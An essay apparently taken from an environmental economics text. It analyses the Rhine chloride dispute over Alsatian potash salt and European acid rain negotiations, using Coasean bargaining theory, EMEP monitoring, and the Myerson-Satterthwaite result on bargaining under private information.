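From 1931 until around the end of the century, potash mines in Alsace, in eastern France, sent waste salt down the Rhine to the Netherlands. The problem took 73 years to leave the Dutch diplomatic agenda, according to Dieperink (2010) in *International water negotiations under asymmetry*, though it should have been easy to bargain over by the standards of cross-border pollution. Only four countries had to pay or act, everyone could trace the salt to its source, and instruments at the Dutch border could measure it.

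The mines dug up a mineral that was about 27 percent potassium chloride, which they sold as fertiliser, and 59 percent ordinary salt, which had no commercial value. At first they heaped the waste beside the pits, where it seeped into Alsace's groundwater. The prefect, the French state's local official, then licensed them to discharge it into the Rhine to protect the groundwater. The Dutch learned of this by accident, when two men from their drinking water companies noticed suspiciously large pipes at a French pipe factory.

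The Netherlands takes about 65 percent of its fresh water from the Rhine, and uses much of it to hold back the sea water that seeps into its low-lying land. Chloride, the part of salt that the negotiators measured, corrodes pipes, can harm greenhouse crops above about 50 milligrams per litre, and spoils the taste of water at around 200 to 300. The World Health Organization has set no health-based limit for it, so the harm was mostly financial, which should have made it easier to bargain over.

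### Agreeing on the facts and the shares

In 1950 the countries along the river began to study its pollution together in the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine. According to the commission's figures, the chloride crossing the Dutch border rose from 180 kilograms a second in 1950 to 265 in 1960. The Alsatian potash mines were the largest single source in 1960, but they contributed only 85 kilograms a second, about a third of the total. French and German soda factories contributed 55, coal mines in Germany's Ruhr 45, and households and natural salt the remaining 80.

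France and Germany accepted the figures but rejected the Dutch conclusion. When the Dutch asked for a freeze at the 1954 level of 225 kilograms a second, the upstream countries replied that the real problem was that the Dutch lived in a low delta with brackish groundwater. This was Coase's point that harm is reciprocal, and it favored the countries making it. A treaty signed at Bern in 1963 set no limits on salt. It gave the commission a legal basis and the power to make proposals, but only by unanimous decision.

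The Dutch then gave ground on who should pay. During talks about research costs they informally dropped the principle that the polluter pays. The mines were said to be too poor to bear the cost alone, and France pointed out that others were polluting the river too. One of the commission's working groups had put the damage to the Netherlands at about 25 million guilders, or some 11 million euros. In October 1972, after a spring in which people in Rotterdam had bought bottled Norwegian water because their own tasted so bad, ministers met in The Hague and agreed to share the cost of storing 60 kilograms a second on land in France. The Dutch share came to about 5 million euros, less than half the estimated damage. (Dieperink gives the damage without a period, so one cannot tell whether the scheme was worth its full cost.)

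The percentages agreed that day lasted for the rest of the dispute, but the total changed. The table applies the 1972 shares to each later plan, in millions of French francs of the time.

| Plan | Total | Netherlands (34%) | France (30%) | Germany (30%) | Switzerland (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972: store 60 kg a second | 100 | 34 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| 1976: inject 20 kg a second underground for ten years | 132 | 44.9 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 7.9 |
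| 1988: store 60 kg a second until 1998 (rejected) | 816.3 | 277.5 | 244.9 | 244.9 | 49.0 |
| 1991: store salt only when the river is too salty (maximum) | 400 | 136 | 120 | 120 | 24 |

Economists would expect some trouble in a bargain among four countries. Deryugina and colleagues cite a proof by Ellingsen and Paltseva that Coase's result is guaranteed only between two parties, because multiple polluters or victims must first coordinate among themselves. Dividing the cost by fixed percentages solved much of that problem on the Rhine. Germany had reason to agree because it also discharged salt and preferred paying to facing Dutch complaints about it. But Germany and Switzerland had agreed to pay only if the total stayed within 100 million francs, so a higher estimate would reopen negotiations on the whole deal.

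### Nowhere to put the salt

Within about a year, the cost estimate had risen. The commission had already considered selling the salt to soda factories, piping it to the English Channel, putting it in a different French river, and shipping it to the North Sea with a fleet of eighteen push boats and 110 barges. Each option was too expensive or too commercially risky. The remaining option was to pile the salt somewhere near the mines. The French rejected a forest that the people of Mulhouse used for recreation. The Germans rejected a site on the Rhine at Fessenheim because the groundwater beneath it flowed into Germany. By November 1973 France had ruled out every site studied, and storage at the next two would have cost about five times the agreed sum. None of the other countries would pay the difference.

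In 1975 France proposed pumping the brine deep underground instead, which was cheaper. The four countries agreed to this in a convention they signed in Bonn on 3 December 1976. Luxembourg also signed but paid nothing. The United Nations' *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution from chlorides* (1985) sets out the plan, under which France would cut the mines' discharges in stages by 60 kilograms a second. The first 20 would go into a layer of limestone 1,500 to 2,000 metres down, at a total cost of 132 million francs.

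People in Alsace feared for their groundwater, which the mines had already damaged once. The region also had high unemployment, new motorways and nuclear power stations, and many felt that the rest of France used it as it pleased. The convention called for injecting brine underground there but offered residents little in return. If the injection caused damage that no contractor would cover, the governments promised only to consult about "a possible contribution". France had asked its partners to accept full liability for such costs, and they had refused.

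The scheme moved a risk from Dutch water users to Alsatian ones, and nobody had paid the Alsatians to accept it. In Coase's terms, the bargain was incomplete because the four governments had left out a party with something to lose. The Alsatians therefore had a reason to oppose the scheme, though local opposition of this kind often looks irrational from a capital city.

### Signed but not ratified

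Switzerland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany had ratified the convention by December 1978. The Dutch, Germans and Swiss also paid their contributions early, hoping that France would ratify sooner. In December 1979 the French government decided not to put the convention to parliament, because it expected to lose the vote. The Netherlands recalled its ambassador from Paris for consultation. The Dutch and Germans left their money with the French treasury to show that they still expected France to carry out the agreement, while Switzerland took its share back in 1981.

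So France had the money and had signed the convention, but owed nothing under it because it was not yet in force. The convention's clause letting either side in a dispute demand binding arbitration had no effect yet either. A government could keep its promise to another government only if it had a majority at home to support it.

A panel of four experts, two of them chosen by the Alsatian authorities, broke the deadlock by concluding that injection was possible and that one site was probably safer than the other. France notified its approval in February 1984, and the convention came into force on 5 July 1985, more than eight years after it was signed. In February 1986, drillers found that the rock at the site judged safer would not absorb enough brine. Furious locals occupied the other site. France never injected the promised brine. From January 1987 it met the first-stage requirement by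 storing 15 kilograms a second on the mines' own land and counting another 5 that a closed factory no longer discharged.

For the second stage, France proposed to store the full 60 kilograms of salt a second until 1998 and then release it gradually into the river, at a cost of 816.3 million francs. In October 1988 the Dutch minister rejected the proposal, though her predecessors had been asking for such a scheme for decades. She thought other chemicals in the Rhine were now more urgent and wanted to spend the money on them. Many growers had also switched to rainwater or to hardier crops. Even within the victim country, however, those who would pay for a deal were not those who needed it. The drinking water companies were upset, and their association complained that the government had saved 100 million guilders by leaving them to spend 300 million on treating water.

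### A smaller deal and a quarrel over its accounts

The protocol that the governments signed on 25 September 1991 was smaller and better designed. According to the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on the Protection of the Rhine* (1994), France would store salt only when chloride at the Dutch border had exceeded 200 milligrams per litre for 24 hours and the river was expected to fall further. The four countries would spend at most 400 million francs on this by the end of 1998. They would also spend up to 32.37 million guilders in the Netherlands to pump salty drainage water from the Wieringermeer, an area of reclaimed land, into the sea instead of Lake IJssel, where a water company had its intake. France and Germany paid 60 percent of the cost of this Dutch scheme. Switzerland got a credit of 12 million francs for salt it had already removed.

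According to Dieperink, the drainage works would cut chloride in the lake by about 30 milligrams per litre. This part of the deal fits Coase's reasoning, since the cheapest remedy may be on the victim's side of the border. The negotiators found this remedy only after they stopped treating the mines as the only place to act.

The protocol also dealt carefully with enforcement. The other countries paid in advance each year, and France could stop storing salt if they didn't. France had to report the quantities stored and return any surplus money at the end. The surplus was large because the river ran higher and less salty than forecast, so the trigger was seldom reached. France stored about 0.96 million tons of salt, while the negotiators had expected about 4.5 million. Switzerland and Germany stopped paying in 1995 and 1996. The Netherlands missed its 1997 payment, then made two payments in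 1998, for a total over the years of 135.7 million francs.

The Netherlands and France disagreed about which storage rate to use in the final accounts. The Netherlands wanted to use the protocol's rate of 61.5 francs a ton. France said that rate served only to set yearly spending limits, and that its real costs were about 167.5 francs a ton because it had stored much less salt than it had prepared for. Before interest, the Netherlands claimed back 102.3 million francs and France offered 55.8 million.

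The award, published as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Case concerning the Auditing of Accounts* (2004), shows how the gap arose. The negotiators had used forecasts in which the cost per ton stayed between 60.6 and 63.1 francs whatever the quantity, so they saw no need to separate fixed costs from running costs. But every forecast assumed that France would store at least 2.9 million tons, and nobody had considered what a ton would cost if the river stayed high and less salt had to be stored.

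The three arbitrators decided unanimously for the Dutch reading. On 12 March 2004, more than four years after the Dutch request for arbitration, they found that France owed 128,855,162 francs including interest. France had to pay 118,855,162 francs (about 18 million euros) at once and could hold back 10 million francs against the rising cost of clearing the stored salt. The arbitrators called the two Dutch payments of 1998 unreasonable, because by then the Netherlands must have known the money was unlikely to be used on the river, and allowed no interest on them. Gilbert Guillaume, the arbitrator France had appointed, agreed with the award but thought the result was unreasonable. He calculated that France would bear 57 percent of the real cost instead of 30, and he thought the two governments should have renegotiated.

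The Dutch had a chance to settle in 1999, when the Swiss offered a compromise that Germany accepted. One Dutch ministry was inclined to reopen talks, but three others refused, preferring to rely on their strong legal case and get their money back. Their refusal was understandable, but it led to years of litigation between friendly neighbours over a difference of about 7 million euros. France then paid immediately. Enforcement worked well once a treaty was in force, the sum at stake was clear and the parties had already promised to arbitrate.

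### The growers go to court

In 1974 three Dutch growers, backed by a clean-water foundation called Reinwater, sued the mines for damages in a Rotterdam court rather than wait for their government. The case, known as Bier after one of the growers' firms, raised the same problem that had stopped the farmers near the Trail smelter. They needed a court that could hear a claim against a polluter abroad. An appeal court in The Hague referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in *Handelskwekerij G. J. Bier BV v Mines de potasse d'Alsace SA* (1976) that victims could choose to sue either where the damage occurred or where the discharge took place. The ruling came on 30 November, three days before the governments signed their convention.

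The claim itself was not resolved until the Hoge Raad's *Kalimijnen* (1988), in which the Dutch supreme court held that the 1976 convention was meant to bind only the states that had signed it. The mines therefore could not use a bargain between governments as a defence against private claims. Meanwhile, North Holland and Amsterdam challenged the prefect's discharge permits in an administrative court in Strasbourg. *Anmerkung zum Urteil des Verwaltungsgerichts Straßburg* (1984), a German commentary, discusses that court's 1983 judgment.

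The three growers' suit changed what each side could expect without a deal, although it did not stop the salt and could never have forced the mines to pay for all the damage downstream. The Dutch minister refused the French plan less than three weeks after the supreme court ruled, and Dieperink lists the growers' success among her reasons. He also thinks France could use the measures agreed in 1991 to defend the mines in further lawsuits.

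### Should the victim pay?

Many people in the Netherlands found it morally offensive to pay France to stop polluting. There is also an economic objection, because if victims pay for harm to stop, others can gain by threatening harm.

Suppose a factory would cost 30 to build and would earn only 10, so nobody would build it for its own sake. Once it stands, running it still earns 10 and does 100 of harm across the border. The neighbours will pay up to 100 to keep it shut and the owner will accept anything above 10. If they meet halfway, the price is 55, and the owner has made 25 from a factory that should never have existed. In general, with a building cost of k, earnings of g and harm of D, building in order to be paid off is profitable when

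(g + D)/2 > k.

The more harm the factory would do, the more profitable the scheme. Existing polluters can use the same scheme by discharging more. The chloride crossing the Dutch border rose from 273 kilograms a second in 1963 to almost 350 in 1970, while the commission was negotiating, but ordinary industrial growth would also have raised it, and Dieperink reports no sign that the mines increased their output to get a better price.

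The Rhine treaties also left little room for a country to pollute more in order to be paid more for cleaning up. The Netherlands paid France about a third of the cost of particular works, rather than what clean water was worth to the Dutch, and France had to bear 30 percent itself. A country that gets back 70 centimes of each franc it spends on cleanup gains nothing by having more to clean, unless it can overstate its costs. The treaties also required each country to offset any increase in its discharges. These two rules remove most of the economic objection, but the moral objection remains.

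The usual reply to the moral objection is that the victim may have no better offer. States had a general duty not to cause serious harm across borders, but in 1972 the Dutch government was unsure that a court would find the salt unlawful, and it did not want to spoil relations with France. The 2004 tribunal said that "polluter pays" is not part of general international law. Dieperink cites Dinar's count of 27 treaties on pollution that flows mainly one way. The downstream state made side payments in 22 of them. The count leaves out disputes that never produced a treaty, so it shows that payment is common in successful bargains, but not that payment makes them succeed. For years, Dutch and German money stayed in the French treasury and kept no salt out of the Rhine.

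### What reduced the salt

At its peak in 1985, the Rhine carried 360 kilograms of chloride a second into the Netherlands. The first stage of the convention removed 20 of these, a quarter of which came from the closed factory. Under the 1991 protocol, France stored an average of about 3.8 kilograms of waste a second over eight years, less than half of it chloride. Together, the measures that the governments had spent so long negotiating removed less than 7 percent of the peak load. They did somewhat more good than a constant reduction of that size would have, because France stored the later salt on the days when the river was saltiest.

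Dieperink attributes much of the wider fall to less salt from other sources, including coal mines, soda works and roads, which needed less salt in milder winters. Dieperink also thinks the agreement to freeze discharges may have helped. A freeze can prevent increases, but it would not reduce the existing load. The load was slightly higher in 1985 than in 1970, before ministers agreed to the freeze.

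The later fall in chloride probably owed more to the decline of the potash mines than to the payments or the courts, and the mines' decline would have cut France's discharge without a treaty. The 1991 protocol lowered France's permitted load from 168 kilograms a second to 108 from the start of 1999, just after the mines were due to reduce production. That cut equals the 60 kilograms a second promised in 1972. The highest chloride reading at the border fell from 246 milligrams per litre in 1997 to 140 in 2002. *The Chlorides Convention*, the river commission ICPR's own history, puts the end of mining at around 1998, but Dieperink says the last mine closed in 2004. High water may also have diluted the salt, so the timing isn't proof. The clearest success of the payments was the drainage scheme at Lake IJssel.

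The bargaining would probably have gone worse without the commission. It gave the four governments one set of measurements, which spared them the argument over basic facts that held up the Trail case, and it narrowed the possible remedies to a few. It also drafted texts and gave ministers a place to meet. But it could not choose a storage site if Germany or France objected, and it had no way to persuade Alsace or the French parliament. The Dutch had asked in 1972 for majority voting and a secretariat with more power to establish facts, but the other countries rejected both.

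The commission also kept the four countries dealing with each other on other kinds of pollution, which gave them a reason to settle the salt dispute. Each government wanted to move on to matters it now thought more important. After the Netherlands won its arbitration in 2004, its government avoided publicity because it would need French cooperation on the river again.

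## Acid rain in Europe: bargaining when nobody knows who harms whom

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from burning coal and oil turn into acids in the air. The acids come down in rain, snow and dry particles, often in another country. They kill fish in lakes, harm forests and wear away stone. Much of the alarm in Europe came from Scandinavia, where people worried about damage from emissions in Britain and in central and eastern Europe (Menz and Seip, 2004).

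The Rhine governments could trace salt up the river, but nobody can trace sulphur back through the air in the same way, and a Norwegian lake receives a mixture from many countries. In the early 1970s no government knew how much of its sulphur landed on each of its neighbours. Each government could also conceal facts from the others, chiefly what it would cost to clean up its power stations and how much it minded the damage at home. Both problems stop bargains, but they need different remedies. Scientists can investigate where the sulphur lands, but asking a government for facts it has concealed isn't enough if it gains by misreporting them.

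### Where the sulphur falls

In 1979, 32 European countries, the European Economic Community, the United States and Canada signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. It set no numerical targets for cutting emissions. Its most useful part was a monitoring network, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), which had started shortly before. In 1984 the governments agreed to share the network's costs.

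EMEP combines governments' reports of their emissions, measurements of sulphur in the air and rain from stations across Europe, and wind records from weather services. A computer model at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute uses the emissions and weather data to calculate where each country's sulphur comes down, and the stations' measurements provide a check. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (Stam, Cesar and Kuula, 1989) describes how researchers used these links between sources and receivers to predict the sulphur falling on about 700 map squares, each 150 kilometres across. Adding up the squares in each country produces a 27-by-27 table in which each entry is the share of one country's emissions that lands in another.

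In symbols, the sulphur that falls on country i is

D_i = Σ_j h_ij(E_j − R_j) + B_i,

where E_j is what country j would emit without any cleaning, R_j is what it removes, h_ij is the share of j's remaining emissions that lands in i, and B_i is sulphur from volcanoes and the rest of the world. The h's are the numbers that nobody had before.

The table showed that a country could be both a polluter and a victim. *Optimal Acid Rain Abatement Policy for Europe* (Halkos and Hutton, 1994) cites EMEP's estimates for Britain in 1990. British power plants and industrial boilers emitted 1,436,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, of which 477,000 fell on Britain itself. The rest fell on neighbouring countries or the sea, or EMEP could not trace it. Another 543,000 tonnes reached Britain from its neighbours. So about a third of Britain's sulphur fell on Britain, and slightly less than half of the traced sulphur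 that fell there was British.

These figures are calculated from emissions that governments report themselves, not measured directly. A large lie would make the model's results differ from the stations' readings, but a small one could pass as ordinary error. EMEP later revised its figures to assign more sulphur to the sea and to unidentified destinations. Even so, governments on both sides of the Cold War were now arguing from the same figures.

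### A flat cut in 1985, tailored cuts in 1994

The first sulphur protocol, signed in Helsinki in 1985, used little of this knowledge. Its members promised to cut either their sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent from the 1980 level by 1993, or the sulphur crossing their borders by 30 percent. The second option relied on EMEP to calculate what crossed the border. It suited the Soviet Union, which could clean up plants in the west and leave those further east alone.

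A flat percentage is easy to negotiate and check, but it takes no account of where the sulphur lands, how sensitive the soil is there, or how much each country must pay to remove a tonne. Halkos and Hutton report that two earlier studies found the money needed for a 30 percent cut, made by cleaning fuels and chimney gases, could have cut Europe's emissions by 40 percent if governments had spent it where cleaning was cheapest. The flat cut was also easy for some members. By 1990, on Halkos and Hutton's figures, five countries had already exceeded it, including France, which was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power.

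Britain refused to join. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, a law journal article with the same title as Stam's paper, contrasts Britain with West Germany, the other large source of sulphur in western Europe. British officials did not believe that acidification was a serious problem in Britain and saw no reason for a new programme. West Germans had recently read reports of widespread damage to their forests, and their government became determined to cut emissions for its own sake as well as its neighbours'. West Germany changed its policy because of what it had learned about the harm at home, without being paid to do so.

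In 1994 governments signed a second protocol in Oslo, with a different target for each country. The negotiators started from critical loads, the most acid that a place's soil and water can take without serious long-term damage. Scientists mapped these loads, compared them with the sulphur falling in 1990, and looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that would close 60 percent of the gap. They used RAINS, a computer model that combines EMEP's table with estimates of what it costs each country to cut emissions. RAINS came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna jointly founded by eastern and western governments. In Halkos and Hutton's calculations, the resulting targets implied removing 28 percent of sulphur in Switzerland by 2000, 76 percent in Britain and 91 percent in what had been East Germany. Governments still haggled over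 the results, and Britain accepted an 80 percent cut only with a 2010 deadline.

### Mäler's acid rain game

Knowing where sulphur falls isn't enough to tell whether a country would gain from an agreement to cut emissions. In *The Acid Rain Game* (1989), the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler tried to work out which countries would gain. He took the movement of sulphur from EMEP and the costs of removing it from IIASA, but nobody had a reliable estimate of the value of the damage.

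Mäler inferred it from what governments were already doing. He assumed that each had cleaned up exactly as far as suited itself, ignoring the harm to others. If c_i′ is the cost of removing one more tonne in country i and d_i is the harm from one more tonne landing there, a selfish but sensible government stops where

c_i′ = h_ii d_i.

We can calculate d_i from c_i′ and h_ii. For example, if the last tonne Britain removed cost £100, and a third of it would have landed in Britain, the method implies that a tonne landing there does £300 of harm.

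Mäler then calculated what the countries would do if they minimised their costs and damage together. Each would now count the harm from its sulphur everywhere, and clean until

c_i′ = Σ_j h_ji d_j.

The total gain came to 6,248 million Deutschmarks a year, or about $2 billion. Europe would have removed about 39 percent of its sulphur, and 11 of the 26 countries would have cut as much as was technically possible. But Andersson (1990) points out in *Government Failure* that the countries that mainly exported their sulphur would have lost unless others compensated them. Britain would have lost the most, because it would have paid for large cuts that mostly benefited other countries.

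Halkos and Hutton repeated the exercise with newer data, cost estimates built up from individual power stations, and damage that grows faster than the sulphur does. They calculated two cooperative outcomes for the year 2000. In one, the countries get the largest possible total gain and some lose. In the other, they get the largest gain possible without any country losing, so nobody needs a side payment. The table shows gains over acting separately, in millions of dollars, for the largest winners and losers. (It keeps the borders of 1990 because the data did.)

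| Country | Largest total gain | Largest gain with no losers |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 37.33 | 20.94 |
| East Germany | 6.08 | 2.00 |
| Netherlands | 5.29 | 1.20 |
| France | 4.06 | 0.05 |
| Czechoslovakia | −2.55 | 0.06 |
| Britain | −2.56 | 0.02 |
| Soviet Union | −2.86 | 0.01 |
| Belgium | −9.43 | 0.02 |
| All 27 countries | 44.5 | 30.6 |

In the first column, ten countries lose a total of about $20 million, while the winners gain about $65 million. The winners could compensate every loser and still keep more than two-thirds of their gain. Without side payments, Europe gives up about a third of the monetary gain and more than half of the extra sulphur removal.

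The two studies' cooperative plans involve similar amounts of sulphur, 4.5 million tonnes for Mäler and 3.1 million for Halkos and Hutton, but their money figures differ by a factor of about 45. The later study used different emission forecasts and a different base year, but Halkos and Hutton conclude that Mäler must also have put a much higher value on damage. Both studies derived that value from the same doubtful assumption that every government was already doing what was best for itself. With EMEP, meteorologists could work out how sulphur moved, but the size of the payments still depended on economists' guesses about the value of the damage.

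The guess also rewards inaction. Under this method, a government that removes little sulphur appears to care little about acid rain and therefore to need a larger payment to join. Andersson notes that a country hoping for such money may pretend to care less about its environment than it does.

Kaitala, Mäler and Tulkens (1993), in *The acid rain game as a resource allocation process*, describe a scheme in which countries do not need to know each other's whole cost and damage curves, and apply it to Finland, Russia and Estonia. At each step, the countries report only what one more tonne would cost to remove and what harm it would do. They then make small cuts where the benefit exceeds the cost, and share the gain so that no country's total cost rises. In the example, cooperation was worth 688 million Finnish marks, and the countries transferred 297 million between them. Doubling the harm per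 tonne in Estonia raised the total gain to 717 million but reduced the payment to Estonia, because Estonia had more reason to clean up for itself and Finland had less to compensate. Estonia therefore had a reason to understate its damage.

Countries have occasionally made payments of this kind. Deryugina and colleagues describe how Japan, worried about sulphur blowing over from China, paid for equipment and training at Chinese coal plants. Plants outside the programme did not install the equipment, which suggests that the payments were the reason the others did. Finland, with support from Norway and Sweden, tried for a decade to get smelters in north-western Russia cleaned up. It achieved nothing because of the turmoil after the Soviet Union's collapse and the difficulty of writing a contract enforceable in Russia, so better figures on the pollution would not have saved the deal.

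### When each side hides what a deal is worth

Bargaining should be easiest when sulphur from one upstream country falls on one downstream country, since there are only two parties and they know who harms whom. Mäler (1990), in *International Environmental Problems*, thought that information was the main difficulty even in this case. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite had proved in 1983 how serious that difficulty is.

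Let c be what it costs the polluter to fit a filter and v what the filter is worth to the victim. Each side knows its own figure and knows only the range in which the other's lies. The ranges overlap, so the filter may or may not be worth fitting. The two might use any procedure to reach a deal, such as sealed bids, rounds of offers or a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

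- each side does best by acting on its own interest, so nobody has to be unusually honest;
- each side can walk away once it knows its own figure;
- no outsider puts in money;
- the parties agree on the filter whenever v is greater than c, and never otherwise.

We can see why by trying to design a procedure that gives both countries a reason to tell the truth. The victim will tell the truth about v only if its statement doesn't raise the price it pays, so we have it pay the polluter's stated cost, c. The polluter will tell the truth about c only if its statement doesn't affect what it receives, so we have it receive the victim's stated value, v. Both are now honest, and they fit the filter exactly when v exceeds c. But the victim then pays less than the polluter receives, so somebody else must supply the difference, which is the whole gain from the deal. More sophisticated procedures can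 change who pays what and when, but they can't remove the need for outside money.

The size of the loss depends on the ranges of possible damage and cost. Suppose the victim's damage, v, and the polluter's cost, c, can each be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The victim makes a sealed offer and the polluter makes a sealed demand. If the offer covers the demand, the price is halfway between the two. In the best equilibrium, the victim offers two-thirds of v plus 8⅓, and the polluter demands two-thirds of c plus 25. Each gives up some deals to get a better price in the others. If the damage is 70 and the cost is 50, the victim offers 55 and the polluter demands about 58. The polluter does not fit the filter, though fitting it would have produced a gain of 20. If the damage is 80 instead, the offer rises to about 62 and they agree on 60.

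Setting the offer equal to the demand shows that they reach a deal only when

v − c ≥ 25,

or a quarter of the range. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure does better on average in this case. To find the loss, measure both figures on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of a gain close to d is then proportional to 1 − d, so the average gain with full information is

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

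Starting the integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives a gain of 9/64, which is 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the possible gain. The parties miss seven of every sixteen worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

If the damage to the victim state is far above the cost of the filter, the polluting state still installs it. The two states fail to agree when the damage is only slightly above the cost, and an outsider cannot tell such a failure from a sensible decision not to install the filter. Real negotiations may also do worse than the best procedure. If the victim makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer half of what the filter is worth to it, and the two states together get only 75 percent of the possible gain.

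The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that the damage exceeds the cost, because the parties can then fix a price above any possible cost and below any possible damage, which both will accept. In the filter example at the start, B would lose 100 and the cost lay somewhere between 30 and 90, so a price of 95 would have suited both whatever the exact cost. Hard bargaining could still have kept them from agreeing, but a better procedure would have prevented that.

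### An official who knows no more than the parties

If bargaining loses some good deals, an authority that gives orders might do better. The usual objection is that it doesn't know the costs and damage. In *Information and the Coase Theorem* (1987), the economist Joseph Farrell compared bargaining with a well-meaning but clumsy official who cannot find out either side's figures and orders whatever is best on average, and found that neither always does better.

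The table applies his comparison to the filter and shows the average gains. In the first column of figures, damage and cost both range from 0 to 100. In the second, cost has the same range, but damage ranges from 50 to 150. All values within a range are equally likely.

| | Damage 0 to 100 | Damage 50 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures known | 16.7 | 52.1 |
| Best voluntary bargaining | 14.1 | 47.3 |
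| Official always orders the filter | 0 | 50.0 |

In the first case, the official's order gains nothing on average, because a filter costs as much as it saves. Bargaining at least picks out the cases where a filter is worthwhile. In the second case, a filter is usually worthwhile. The official sometimes orders one that costs more than it saves, but the parties lose more by haggling over filters they should fit. An order is therefore better than bargaining when the average case is clear and only the exceptions are in doubt.

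Farrell's official can give orders that nobody can walk away from, and that power matters more than what the official knows. Between states, nobody has that power until the states agree to it. In 1988 the members of the European Community adopted a directive that limited sulphur emissions from large power plants and required Britain to cut these emissions by 60 percent by 2003. A court could enforce the directive, but the Community could adopt it only by unanimous vote. Each government could therefore block it, and the different national limits show what some governments got in return for agreeing.

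### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can test how much hidden information matters, because the experimenter knows every payoff and can see which deals people miss. Hoffman and Spitzer ran bargaining experiments in 1982, which Deryugina and colleagues summarise. They put subjects in groups of two or three and gave one person, the controller, the right to choose among several sets of payoffs. The others could talk to the controller and offer part of their earnings in return for a different choice. The experimenter enforced any agreement. When everyone knew all the payoffs and there was one controller, the groups chose the outcome with the largest total payoff in 89.5 percent of 114 decisions.

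That design could not distinguish people who wanted the largest total from people who wanted to be fair. In 1985, Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee changed it so that each individual earned more by cooperating, and 97 percent of the subjects' decisions were efficient. According to a later review by Peter Bohm, subjects playing for small sums tend to choose a fair division over the largest total, but move towards the largest total as the sums grow.

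In Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments, subjects succeeded substantially less often when they had limited information and two controllers had to act jointly. Later evidence on information is mixed. A 2007 review by Colin Camerer and Eric Talley reported that subjects did well even when each knew only their own payoffs, but worse when one side knew more than the other, because the less informed side became reluctant to trade. A statistical summary of the experiments, also from 2007, found that information and face-to-face talks raised the chance of an efficient result, while transaction costs and time limits lowered it.

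The good results with private payoffs do not refute Myerson and Satterthwaite. Their theorem predicts a loss of 16 percent in the uniform case with the best procedure, and a loss that modest is hard to detect in a small experiment. People bargaining face to face may also be more honest than the theorem assumes, though a diplomat with instructions from home has less freedom to be honest.

Larger groups do better in the laboratory than outside it. Rachel Croson concluded in a 2009 review that the Coase theorem held up in experiments with more participants and more complicated bargaining. But Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied American oil companies that shared an underground field and would all have gained by pumping it as a unit. Four or five companies could reach an agreement. Ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups could not agree at all. The companies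 also had private estimates of what their parts of the field were worth, which made bargaining harder. Twenty-seven countries with different soils and power stations are more like these companies than like students in an experiment.

### Payments that need no disclosure

Some economists have tried to design payments that work without anyone revealing anything. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a transfer to each participant of

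T_i = (a_i − A) × p(Ω),

where a_i is what the participant does to help, A is the average over all participants, and p is a price that depends on an outcome Ω that everyone can observe. Imagine that countries remove 100 tonnes of sulphur each on average and the price turns out to be 10. A country that removes 120 tonnes receives 200, and one that removes 80 pays 200. The payments always add up to zero, so the scheme needs no outside money. No country has to report its costs. A country with cheap ways to cut will use them because they earn money, and one with expensive ways will pay instead. If conditions turn out worse than expected, the price rises by a formula fixed in advance.

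Andrei and Garlappi prove that this produces the best result possible when information stays private. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result doesn't rule this out because Andrei and Garlappi drop some of its conditions. They assume so many small participants that none affects the average. In a group of n equal countries, one more tonne from a single country also raises the average by 1/n of a tonne, so the country earns only 1 − 1/n of the price. This hardly matters with 27 countries, but with two it halves the reward, and a large country could also move the price. Andrei and Garlappi say they don't address the case of few participants.

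The scheme also needs somebody to set the price, which must equal the total benefit to everyone of a little more effort. For acid rain, that benefit is the damage figure on which Mäler and his successors differed widely. The price would also have to vary by country, because cutting a tonne of emissions in Britain protects different forests from cutting a tonne in Spain. EMEP's table could show where each country's emissions land, but setting the prices would also require putting a value on the forests.

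Consent is another problem. Andrei and Garlappi show that everyone would vote for their scheme over an ordinary tax if they voted before learning their private information, but some participants would expect to lose from it afterwards. European governments already knew a good deal about their own positions when they negotiated, and a country like Britain, which expected to remove less than the average, could have predicted that it would have to pay.

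*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) deals with ignorance rather than concealment. Two firms, one upstream and one downstream, start without knowing their own payoffs and learn them by trial and error. The downstream firm offers payments for particular actions and adjusts them as it learns. Over many rounds, the average shortfall from the best joint result shrinks to zero. This is encouraging for parties who start out knowing little, but the model requires the polluter to choose whatever has paid best so far, given the current offer. A government that expects decades of talks has good reason to refuse a good offer this year to get a better one next year, which the polluter in the model never does.

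### What a monitoring body can settle

EMEP could settle where the sulphur fell because no government already had the answer, and scientists in any country could check the result against readings from the stations. Some error remained, but no state could gain much from it for long. A monitoring body can largely remove this kind of ignorance, but that doesn't always make a deal easier. Governments sometimes agree more readily before they know whether they will win or lose. Once Britain could see that its sulphur mostly fell elsewhere, it had a better argument for refusing to pay for cuts.

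Outsiders can partly check what it would cost a country to cut its emissions. An engineer who knows a power station's age, size and fuel can estimate the cost of cutting its emissions, and Halkos and Hutton based their cost curves on this kind of information. In *A Scheme for Sharing the Costs of Reducing Sulfur Emissions in Europe*, Bergman, Cesar and Klaassen considered what would happen if countries deceived each other about their figures. They thought that cooperation might still be worthwhile, and that outsiders could check both the cost estimates and the targets for reducing sulphur.

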